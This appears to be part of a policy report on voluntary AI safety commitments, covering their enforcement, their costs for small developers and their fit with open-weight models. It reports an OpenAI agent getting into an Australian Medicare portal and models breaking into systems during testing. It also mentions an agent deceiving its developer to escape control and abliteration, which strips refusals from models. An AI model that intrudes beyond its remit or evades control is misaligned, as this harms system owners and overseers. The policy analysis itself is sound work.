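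One of the institute's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually because there is no longer a clear line at which a company must act. The experts still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed in the industry, and it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic has kept many of its procedures for finding out whether a model is dangerous, but it now promises less about how it will respond to the results.

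By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of them want several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that everyone can verify. A joint stop would address the collective action problem, but the companies haven't specified what would trigger or end a pause or who would decide, and none has promised to go first.

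### An agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

It matters who discloses an intrusion first, because the victim may not know about it. According to PYMNTS, some of the organisations whose systems OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during testing this summer never noticed. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what the agent accessed or fix the weakness it used.

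Neither the Paris Call nor the White House accord existed on 10 September. These earlier promises did.

- The Seoul commitments: OpenAI had agreed to work toward sharing information. The text gives no deadline and doesn't say that an affected government must hear about an incident.
- The Hiroshima code: developers should work towards reporting and sharing information about incidents. They should also watch for problems once a model is in use, which bears on the month or more that OpenAI took to notice.
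- The White House commitments of 2023 (national): companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, again without a deadline.
- The EU code of practice (regional): OpenAI has signed it, and it does have deadlines. Companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and have five days for a serious breach of cybersecurity.

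Under the first three texts, OpenAI can say that it did share the information, though slowly, since none of them defines "slow". Under the EU code, a five-day limit would have run out by 5 September even if OpenAI had found out on the last day of August. However, signatories use that code to show that they comply with European law, and their reports go to the authorities responsible for that law. It is doubtful whether the code covers an intrusion in Australia.

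California's law probably wouldn't have helped either. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of its definitions of the term require death, injury or a catastrophe. An agent getting into a portal wouldn't count on its own. It would count if, for instance, the agent had also deceived its developer to escape control, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

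Before this came to light, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, so it didn't break an internal rule. Google DeepMind's framework at least says that the company aims to share information with the authorities if a model poses a serious danger to the public that the company hasn't dealt with. Anthropic has a procedure for classifying incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines.

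One case can't show how OpenAI usually behaves, and the company did eventually report the access. But the case does show that a promise to "work toward" sharing information requires little, since a company could take six months to report and make the same defence. In October the US government assigned an official to set up ways to report AI incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

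### What can make a voluntary promise hold?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still pay for it in reputation, in lost customers or in court.

Reputation has some effect on what companies disclose. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has a stake in saying so, but five of the nine companies answered the survey, and he says there was little interest at the start. xAI, however, did not respond, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. A company that cares little about its reputation for safety can stop taking part.

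There is less sign that reputation can stop a company from doing something profitable. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led a public statement criticising the risks Anthropic takes. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Investors had only a day to respond to the statement, but Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had been public for nine months.

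Employees can make reputation matter more because they know when a company's conduct differs from its documents. Yet of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which is unlikely to encourage others to speak out.

Customers could refuse to buy from a company that breaks its promises. Large customers have some reason to be careful. The European Central Bank, for example, gave the biggest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reports. A bank in that position might well ask its AI supplier for proof of testing. But customers can also push a company to drop its limits. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic kept its voluntary limits because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic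 surveillance, and lost the contract.

Consumer-protection law is the most promising of the three because courts can enforce it. American law generally forbids businesses to mislead consumers about their products, so a voluntary statement can become a legal risk. Suppose a company advertises that independent experts test every model before release, then releases one that nobody outside the company has tested. No one can sue it for breaking an international accord, but a state attorney general could argue that it deceived its customers.

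In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that they used a consumer-protection approach modelled on New Mexico's case against Meta. The suit is about harm to children, so it may not test whether breaking a safety commitment counts as deception.

This kind of law works best on definite statements of fact. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company didn't "recognize the importance" of red-teaming. It is also hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it, as Anthropic did. If only definite promises create legal risk, a company's lawyers will advise it to make vague ones.

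### Do promises without enforcement change conduct?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, thinks signatories don't keep their promises. He told Global News that he has nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

The retreat from the pledges to pause supports his view, as does the fact that eight companies missed the Seoul deadline by at least ten months, apparently without penalty. But "never" is too strong, because some promises have had effects without a regulator.

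The clearest example is from May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its tests couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its safety framework. As a precaution, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards that the framework prescribed, protecting the model's weights better and making the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. Anthropic might have done this without a written policy, but it had a strong commercial incentive to assume the model was below the threshold, and the policy already specified what to do when tests were inconclusive.

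Such policies have also become more common. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and sixteen months later there were twelve. Every company on METR's list is a Seoul signatory, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, had no framework in June 2026. This suggests that signing made a difference, though companies that already planned to write a framework were presumably more willing to sign. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for releasing a model and some form of oversight, and most deal with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company that writes its first framework today can copy much of it from existing ones, which lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have also drawn on.

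Similar ideas have reached China by other routes. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed national commitments promising red-teaming and pre-release safety assessments. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a developer shouldn't cross. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluations, so developers there, as in the West, seem to adopt the language of safety more readily than they publish evidence for it.

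Voluntary promises therefore appear to work best where keeping them requires little sacrifice, or where a company is already inclined to be careful but lacks a procedure. They are weakest when a company would have to give up a lead over its rivals, which is the situation the Seoul promise was meant for. A market leader can also benefit by gaining a reputation for safety from good documents, then dropping the more demanding commitments if a competitor gets close.

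Martin-Bariteau wants people to follow up on the promises, and not all of them need to be regulators. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory could publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what it did about each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, so such reporting is evidently feasible. Neither the Paris Call nor the White House accord requires it, so anyone who repeats the study in 2027 will again have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

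## Do compliance costs fall harder on small developers?

A safety commitment that costs every developer about the same takes a larger share of a small developer's income. The accords have probably cost small developers little, because signing is voluntary and the texts require little that is expensive. Laws modelled on the accords could cost small developers more. Mid-sized challengers would then be most at risk, since lawmakers tend to exempt the smallest companies from the heaviest duties.

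### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

If meeting a commitment costs the same whatever a developer's size, it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. The money might pay for a few people to write the safety framework, handle incident reports and deal with evaluators. At an illustrative $5 million a year, the cost would be 0.0125% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion and 25% for a start-up with $20 million.

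Other costs recur with every release. If a developer releases *n* models a year and testing each one costs *E*, the burden becomes (*F* + *nE*)/*R*. If *E* is $1 million, a large company that releases ten models pays $15 million in all, or 0.0375% of its revenue. A start-up that releases two pays $7 million, or 35%. Costs that grow with use, such as monitoring customers' requests for signs of misuse, fall more evenly, because a company with few customers has few requests to monitor.

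Delays can hurt both small and large developers. A start-up that spends $3 million a month and has $36 million in the bank uses up a twelfth of its cash if it waits a month for an evaluator. A large company can keep selling its previous model, but if its new model would have brought in an extra $300 million a month, it loses that revenue and its rivals get a month to catch up. A rule that held back only the most advanced models could therefore help smaller developers.

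Leading companies seem well aware of what they could lose by delaying. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Yet TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that none of the companies supporting the proposal had publicly named a model it would delay.

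The formula assumes that *F* is the same for everyone, which is doubtful. A company whose model can barely write working code doesn't need months of expert testing to find out whether it can help with cyberattacks. Latecomers can also copy what others have written. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had published its Seoul safety framework by December 2025, when IBM still had not. Small companies can evidently manage the paperwork, but testing and security are likely to be harder for them.

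Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. OpenAI had record revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but its losses also grew, as The American Conservative points out. An unprofitable leader and an unprofitable start-up both pay for safety with investors' money, so what each can afford depends largely on how much it can raise.

### When would a leader welcome the cost?

A company might support a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), using an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When something raises the small firms' costs, they supply less at any given price. The price rises, and some of the small firms' customers move to the dominant firm.

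The dominant firm's own costs may rise as well, so it gains only if the price rises by more than its average cost. Let *P* be the price, *q* the amount it sells and *C* its total cost. Its profit is *Pq* − *C*. If it keeps selling the same amount after the rule comes in, its profit changes by *q*Δ*P* − Δ*C*, which is positive when

Δ*P* > Δ*C*/*q*.

Suppose a dominant firm sells 100 million units. A rule raises its costs by 20 cents per unit and its small rivals' costs by 50 cents per unit, and the market price rises by 50 cents. The firm pays $20 million more in costs but takes in $50 million more in revenue, so it gains $30 million. It doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war, and it gains even if its rivals stay in business.

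A fixed cost works differently because it doesn't change what a developer pays to serve one more customer. A small developer that stays in business therefore has no particular reason to raise its price or sell less. The leader gains mainly if the cost forces some developers to close or keeps new ones from starting, and one closure could be enough to offset the leader's own cost. If the leader makes 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar of revenue, it needs $10 million of new revenue to recover its $5 million fixed cost. It would get that from the closure of a start-up with $20 million of revenue if half of the start-up's business came to the leader.

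In practice several conditions have to hold before this pays.

- The rivals have to bear the cost. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio applies the theory to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, which Anthropic would adopt by itself while asking governments to require it of competitors. As Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues, a constraint that a company imposes on itself becomes an advantage only if the state extends it to the others. An accord that rivals can ignore doesn't meet this condition, though customers or governments may press them to comply anyway.
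- The customers have to go to the company that supported the rule. They might choose another leader, or run an open-weight model themselves. If three leaders shared the customers equally, each would need rivals with three times as much business to disappear.
- The rule has to hurt rivals that matter. Anthropic's most dangerous competitors are OpenAI and Google, which would hardly notice $5 million.
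- The leader's own cost has to be small compared with what it can win.

Il Foglio also borrows the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Il Foglio says Amodei is both the preacher and the bootlegger. This may be unfair to him, but his sincerity doesn't determine whether a rule he supports is good or harmful, or whether his company would profit from it.

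### What do testing and compliance really cost?

Actual costs vary enormously depending on what a company is paying for. The plan for embedded evaluators is near the top of the range, with Anthropic and Accenture each expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

For Anthropic that averages $200 million a year, forty times the illustrative $5 million. It is 0.5% of $40 billion but ten times the start-up's $20 million revenue.

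But this also makes the plan an odd way to drive out start-ups. If Anthropic again earned 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar of revenue, it would need to win $400 million of business a year to recover its money. Twenty start-ups with annual revenue of $20 million each would have to close, and all their customers would have to switch to Anthropic. The strategy makes more sense against larger challengers, which have more business to lose.

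One such challenger is Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to companies and governments. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha of Germany in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Anthropic was valued at $965 billion that summer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. An investment of $1 billion is about 0.1% of Anthropic's value and 5% of the merged company's. It also exceeds the $600 million that the German retail group Schwarz has committed to Cohere's next funding round.

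However, no accord requires Cohere to spend anything close to the $1 billion that Anthropic chose to put into developing a new kind of evaluation.

Automated tests are much cheaper. In 2025 a Princeton-led team ran AI agents 21,730 times for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using nine models and nine sets of tasks. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. Harder tests use more computing power. A hundred attempts at UK AISI's simulated network could take ten billion tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, that would cost $50,000, which even a small developer could probably afford.

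Testing by people costs more. If six specialists spend three 40-hour weeks trying to get round a model's safeguards, they work 720 hours, which costs $216,000 at an illustrative $300 an hour. A cautious developer would want separate teams for biology and cybersecurity. Studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful also need volunteers and sometimes a laboratory.

For European law there are several estimates of compliance costs from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

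| Who produced the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, in its impact assessment | One average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000 | €6,000–7,000 to comply, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification |
| CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, for the Commission | A quality management system, for a company that has none | €193,000–330,000 to set up, then about €71,400 a year |
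| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act | A small or medium-sized company with turnover of €10 million and one high-risk system | Up to €400,000 |

By the Commission's figures, compliance and verification together cost 5 to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation puts the cost at 4% of turnover. Its most alarming claim, that this would take 40% of the company's profit, assumes that the company keeps 10% of its turnover as profit. Researchers at CEPS objected that many companies already have a quality management system and wouldn't have to build one from nothing.

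None of these estimates is about frontier models. "High-risk" in the Act refers to uses such as screening job applicants, and the 2021 proposal did not yet contain the rules for general-purpose models. The estimates do support the fixed-cost argument in one respect, because a quality management system has a minimum price. For a company with revenue of €1 million, the system could take between a fifth and a third of the first year's revenue.

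For a frontier developer, the cost of training a model is a better comparison. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. The figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments. Compliance at $5 million a year would have cost almost as much as the run. It would have cost about an eighth as much as training GPT-4, which Epoch AI researchers estimated at about $40 million. The share falls as training runs get larger, which again favours the companies that can afford the largest ones. A fixed compliance cost also takes up a larger share of a developer's budget if it trains its models more efficiently.

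### The critics' case and Cohere's part in it

The American Conservative argues that onerous rules will "strangle new companies in the cradle", since only rich, established companies will be able to meet them. AI Central, a newsletter, similarly argues that the White House accord's signatories already operate all four of its layers of control, whereas smaller competitors and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch if the accord became law. The newsletter offers little evidence about which controls smaller companies already have. If it is right, though, the accord is close to ideal for raising rivals' costs, because the leaders would pay almost nothing extra.

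Some American officials share the suspicion. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the leading companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs. According to TechRadar, Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging the government to regulate them seems like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Aidan Gomez is chief executive of Cohere, one of the companies that such rules might harm. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay, he accuses a few dominant companies of using fear to gain control over everyone else's rules, and calls them a cartel. He agrees that "AI needs guardrails" but objects to letting the dominant companies write them.

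Gomez's argument is mainly about authorship, but one of his examples shows how authorship can raise costs. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating agencies for its capital rules without publishing criteria that a fourth could meet. The agencies' customers were the companies whose bonds they rated. Gomez says that 25 years later there were still only three. The commission had approved several more in the meantime, but mergers brought the number back down. If governments recognised only three evaluators of AI models, those three could charge high prices, and a small developer might wait months while they evaluated OpenAI's models.

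Demands for independence could have the same effect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators inside AI companies shouldn't have other significant business with those companies. The condition is sensible, but few organisations both have the necessary skills and lack such business, so it would probably make evaluators scarcer at first.

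Cohere made the cost argument more directly three years earlier. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), its submission to a US Senate forum, Cohere complained of regulatory capture, which it said usually places "larger burdens on newer entrants". It asked for performance-based duties that are "proportional to scale and sophistication". Under a performance-based rule, a developer must achieve a set result but can choose how, so a small company can use a cheaper method if it works.

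These proposals serve Cohere's own interests, though they may still be right. Cohere wanted government agencies to buy from newer AI companies, and it wanted tax credits for businesses that did so. Gomez also told Axios (2023) that companies selling AI to other businesses, as Cohere does, need different rules from those selling to consumers. But Cohere is poor evidence that small developers oppose all commitments, since by October 2023 it had signed both the White House commitments and a voluntary Canadian code.

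Gomez also gives less weight to catastrophic risk than Amodei does. In September he challenged doomsday predictions at a Canadian AI conference (Kervin, 2026, *AI companies need to show their work*). Cohere told the Senate in 2023 that existential fear was a distraction from more immediate risks, and perhaps a convenient one for incumbents. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will find almost any test for it too expensive, so part of the disagreement about compliance costs is about how much the tests are worth.

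Cohere's CEO told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks are real, but that the solutions should come from the public and governments in consultation with industry, with global coordination (Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Eight weeks after he published his attack on the cartel, Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. He can defend this as consistent with his position, since at least six governments also signed.

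### Can small developers avoid the cost?

Small developers can avoid the direct cost of an accord by not signing it. One that stays out of the Paris Call, for example, pays nothing, so its *F*/*R* is zero.

Several smaller developers signed anyway, including Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, presumably because they expected to gain more than they would have to spend. Their signing shows only that the Paris Call costs them little. A developer that has to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" can sign without knowing what an evaluation costs, but it might refuse to sign a text that required one before every release.

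Common standards could make even a demanding accord cheaper to follow. *Setting the Rules*, Digital Watch's summary of a panel discussion, records the argument that small companies can rely on open standards instead of building their own risk-management systems. Leading developers would then have paid for much of the expensive early work, such as finding out which tests are informative, and others could use the results. Another panellist said that standards help trustworthy suppliers stand out. This probably helps a small company more than it helps OpenAI, because a bank needs more proof from a supplier it has never heard of.

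The saving depends on the leaders sharing what they have learned, for instance by putting full test protocols in the Paris Call's public repository.

How evaluators are paid matters at least as much, because a pooled fund of the kind Anthropic favours helps small developers only if large ones are willing to subsidise them. Suppose the fund pays $5 million each to evaluate the large company and the start-up from the earlier illustration. If both contribute in proportion to revenue, the start-up pays about $5,000 of the $10 million and the large company pays the rest. If both pay the same fee, the start-up again pays $5 million, or 25% of its revenue.

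Kahn (2026) argues in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The article responds to Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who compared the regulation Amodei wants to the notoriously slow American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn's point is true, but an industry can thrive with only a few large companies left in it. The experience of other regulated industries is therefore relevant to small AI developers only if it shows what happened to the small companies in those industries.

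### Whom do the thresholds catch?

Lawmakers can spare small developers by applying the most expensive duties only above a threshold. The Paris Call has no threshold, so Synthesia makes the same promises as OpenAI and has to rely on the words "proportionate to the risk" for any lighter treatment. Two laws, one regional and one state, set numerical thresholds.

| Law | Line | What happens above it | What happens just below it |
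|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations used in training | The law presumes systemic risk; the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Basic duties for general-purpose models remain, such as documentation and a summary of training content |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents | The frontier duties don't apply |
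| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The developer must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | The lighter duties for frontier developers remain |

New York's RAISE Act, after amendments, broadly follows the Californian approach.

A rough cost estimate indicates which developers can reach the compute thresholds. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can realistically perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours, which a developer would split among thousands of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million.

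A well-funded start-up can afford the $14 million training run that reaches the European threshold. If compliance then costs $5 million a year, one year of it adds 36% to the cost of the run. At the Californian threshold, the same $5 million adds less than 4%. The European threshold is therefore more likely to apply to developers for whom the fixed cost is a serious burden.

Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU AI Act's compute threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models that had probably passed the threshold. That number will keep rising as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold, which the Act allows it to do.

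Compute thresholds also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as the best closed models of the time on many tests. The European Commission can cover some of these models by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this makes it harder for a small developer to predict its obligations.

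The revenue threshold protects developers that can't yet afford the full duties. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $5 million compliance cost is 1% of revenue. That is eighty times the share borne by the company with $40 billion in revenue, but it is unlikely to put the smaller developer out of business.

A company just below the $500 million line has some reason to stay there. If it earns 25 cents of profit on each additional dollar of revenue, it needs another $20 million of revenue to cover the $5 million compliance cost, so it would be slightly worse off with revenue of $510 million than with $499 million. This shouldn't matter much to a start-up whose revenue doubles every year, because it would grow from $500 million to $520 million in about three weeks. If crossing the line cost $200 million a year, as Anthropic's evaluation plan does, a company would need an extra $800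 million of revenue to break even. It might delay growing, or sell itself to a larger rival that already complies.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that intends to build extremely capable AI before it sells anything, had raised about $3 billion by 2025. However powerful its models, it could remain outside the heaviest Californian duties for years, as long as no company with large revenue controls it. (The law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so Google DeepMind can't escape by being a separate company.)

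The American Conservative treats thresholds as suspicious. It recalls that in the 1930s Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, proposed trade associations to keep prices high, and that his plan applied only to companies with at least 50 employees. But exempting smaller companies weakens the magazine's other claim, that the rules will strangle start-ups. Leading companies could still gain from the exemption if the exempt companies were too small to compete with them and the rules hurt those that had grown large enough to try.

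Mid-sized developers have the strongest complaint about compliance costs. Fortune (2026) describes Cohere and Mistral as among the only prominent companies building large-scale models outside the United States and China. Both are too large to count as small businesses under EU law, which sets the threshold at 250 employees, but they have much less revenue than OpenAI or Google. A single size threshold groups such companies with either start-ups or the leading developers, although they differ from both.

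Duties that increase in steps would suit small developers better. Every developer of a general-purpose model could run a cheap automated test for dangerous capabilities, and only those whose models scored high enough to cause alarm would have to pay for specialists and outside evaluators. The cost would then depend on how dangerous the model was rather than on who made it. A small developer with a dangerous model would still face a large bill, but exempting it would expose the public to the same danger from a company with fewer people to manage it. Governments that wanted to keep such a developer in business could pay for part of the evaluation.

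## Can developers of open-weight models keep these promises?

Developers of open-weight models can keep most of these promises until they publish the weights, but only some of them afterwards. The Paris Call seems to account for this, because it words its two most awkward passages so that an open-weight developer could sign.

A company that keeps its weights private controls access to its model. If it learns that criminals are using the model to break into hospital computers, it can close their accounts, add a filter or take the model offline the same day. A developer that has published its weights can't see what people do with their copies, delete those copies or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. It can warn the public, release a safer version and ask websites to stop offering the old one, but anyone who already has the old model can keep using it.

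Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter supporting open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed the letter. Thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate, according to *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a submission by the European think tank CFG.

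### Which promises survive publication?

The table sorts the main commitments in the Government.nl version of the Paris Call by whether a developer can still keep them after publishing the weights.

| Commitment | Can an open-weight developer keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support independent evaluation | Yes | Evaluators can test the model before release, and anyone can test it afterwards |
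| Publish non-sensitive test results | Yes | The developer needs only its own results |
| Carry out rigorous internal red-teaming | Yes, before release | The developer can go on looking for flaws later, but can't repair other people's copies |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | In part | The developer knows its own version, but not what others have turned it into |
| Share information on serious incidents | In part | The developer hears only about incidents that somebody reports |
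| Comply with safety standards "across the model lifecycle" | In part | The developer can't apply a correction to copies it doesn't run |
| Monitor new capabilities in real time | Only while it has control | Users may give the model new abilities without telling anyone |
| Be able to shut the model down | Only while it has control | The developer can't switch off other people's computers |

Open-weight developers do better than closed ones at allowing outside evaluation. A closed developer can turn away a critical evaluator or offer only a few days of access, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, as METR has already done.

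The timing of evaluations matters more for developers of open-weight models, though, and the Paris Call doesn't specify when they should happen. If evaluators find a serious danger in a closed model a month after release, the company can still withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so the same finding mostly serves to warn potential victims.

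### "Within their control"

Developers promise mechanisms "to shut down model operations within their control". Without the last three words, Mistral AI would have had to stop publishing weights or make a promise it couldn't keep.

But the phrase also means that the more control a developer gives away, the less it promises. If two companies train equally dangerous models, the one that sells access must be able to shut down everything its customers use, while the one that publishes the weights must be able to shut down only the copies it runs itself. The second company has the lighter duty even though its model is harder to contain. The drafters did not offset this by requiring more of open-weight developers before release.

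It is also unclear who is responsible for a copy on another company's servers. If a cloud provider offers customers a Mistral model, the provider can switch that copy off, but only "developers of frontier models" make the shutdown promise. The provider could say it didn't develop the model, and Mistral could say it doesn't control the servers.

ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has argued that AI is still software and that its operators can disconnect it. This is true of any single copy, but the operator of an open-weight model is whoever downloaded it, and that person may be the one misusing it.

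### The clause on removing safeguards

Developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards", give abliteration as an example, and agree that dealing with the risk is important. Abliteration means altering a model so that it no longer refuses requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, explains in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that this adds no new behaviour and doesn't make the model more capable. It lets people get answers that the model would otherwise withhold, and nobody may have checked those answers for accuracy.

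If abliteration only uncovers what a model could already do, a developer can deal with part of the risk before release. It can leave the most hazardous material out of the training data and have evaluators test a version that doesn't refuse. That test shows what would happen if a closed model's safeguards failed, but for an open-weight model it shows what some users will have within weeks. Neither measure is complete, since a skilled user might teach the model what the developer left out. Developers could still have promised both, but in the Paris Call they only acknowledge the problem.

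They also acknowledge the importance of "preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes". An open-weight developer can cite these words against any government that proposes to restrict publication. The clause doesn't single out open models either, because "circumvention" also covers users who get around a closed model's refusals.

Defenders of abliteration say it helps security researchers understand how AI behaves. Flick finds this plausible but thinks the harm from publicly available abliterated models outweighs the benefit. Researchers could study open weights even if abliterated versions were harder to find, so the case for open-weight development doesn't depend on this dispute.

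Hugging Face could do more about this than most signatories because it runs a platform where people share models, including many of the abliterated ones. Restricting them wouldn't delete existing copies, but it would probably put off some amateurs. The Paris Call has no specific commitment for platforms, only a general principle that everyone in AI is responsible according to their role.

### Why did open-weight companies sign?

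None of the three companies most closely associated with open weights seems to have explained its signature publicly. Their earlier statements suggest some reasons.

Black Forest Labs, which makes image and video models, probably has the clearest reason to support the Paris Call. Its chief executive, Robin Rombach, told G7 leaders in June that open models can be misused and are difficult to withdraw, and that governments can help with safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted regulation (*Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation*, 2026). A common evaluation framework would give him the standards he asked for. But he singled out sexual deepfakes and child abuse material as misuses, whereas the Paris Call concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. He also warned that "a climate of fear around open technology" would leave the world dependent on a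 few companies, so he had reason to want the Call's sentence about preserving the benefits of open models.

Hugging Face advocates what it calls "responsible openness" on its policy page. In 2023 its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told a US congressional committee that all AI systems, however open, need clear documentation and better risk evaluation. The promise to disclose capabilities and risks fits that position well.

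Mistral's position is harder to judge, because Mensch has harshly criticised American companies' safety campaigns. In June he said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Mensch called the American debate a cover for the "negligence" of some rivals, though he also said that companies need systems to contain AI agents. Four days after the signing, an AFP report in Boursorama's *IA* (2026) still said that Mistral saw the calls for a slowdown as an American tactic to cement a lead.

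These positions are compatible with signing the Paris Call, which does not require signatories to slow down. Mensch thinks recent accidents with agents came from poor design and supervision, which shutdown mechanisms and incident reports are meant to address.

### What is a four-month lead worth?

Closed developers sell exclusive access to their models, but comparable open-weight models soon follow. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that charges a high price for a new ability can therefore expect customers to have a downloadable alternative about four months later, if they have the computers to run it.

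The estimate is rough. An earlier one by Epoch AI was three months and 7 points, so open models haven't obviously been catching up on this index. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months ever since the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, and notes that such comparisons use simple set-ups rather than the coding tools that companies train their models to use. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the true lag could be closer to eight months.

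Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, including DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. No Chinese company is on either list of Paris Call signatories, so the open-weight developers nearest the frontier have mostly not made these promises. CFG says Mistral doesn't compete at the frontier, but Mensch says its newest model beats some leading Chinese ones on certain tests.

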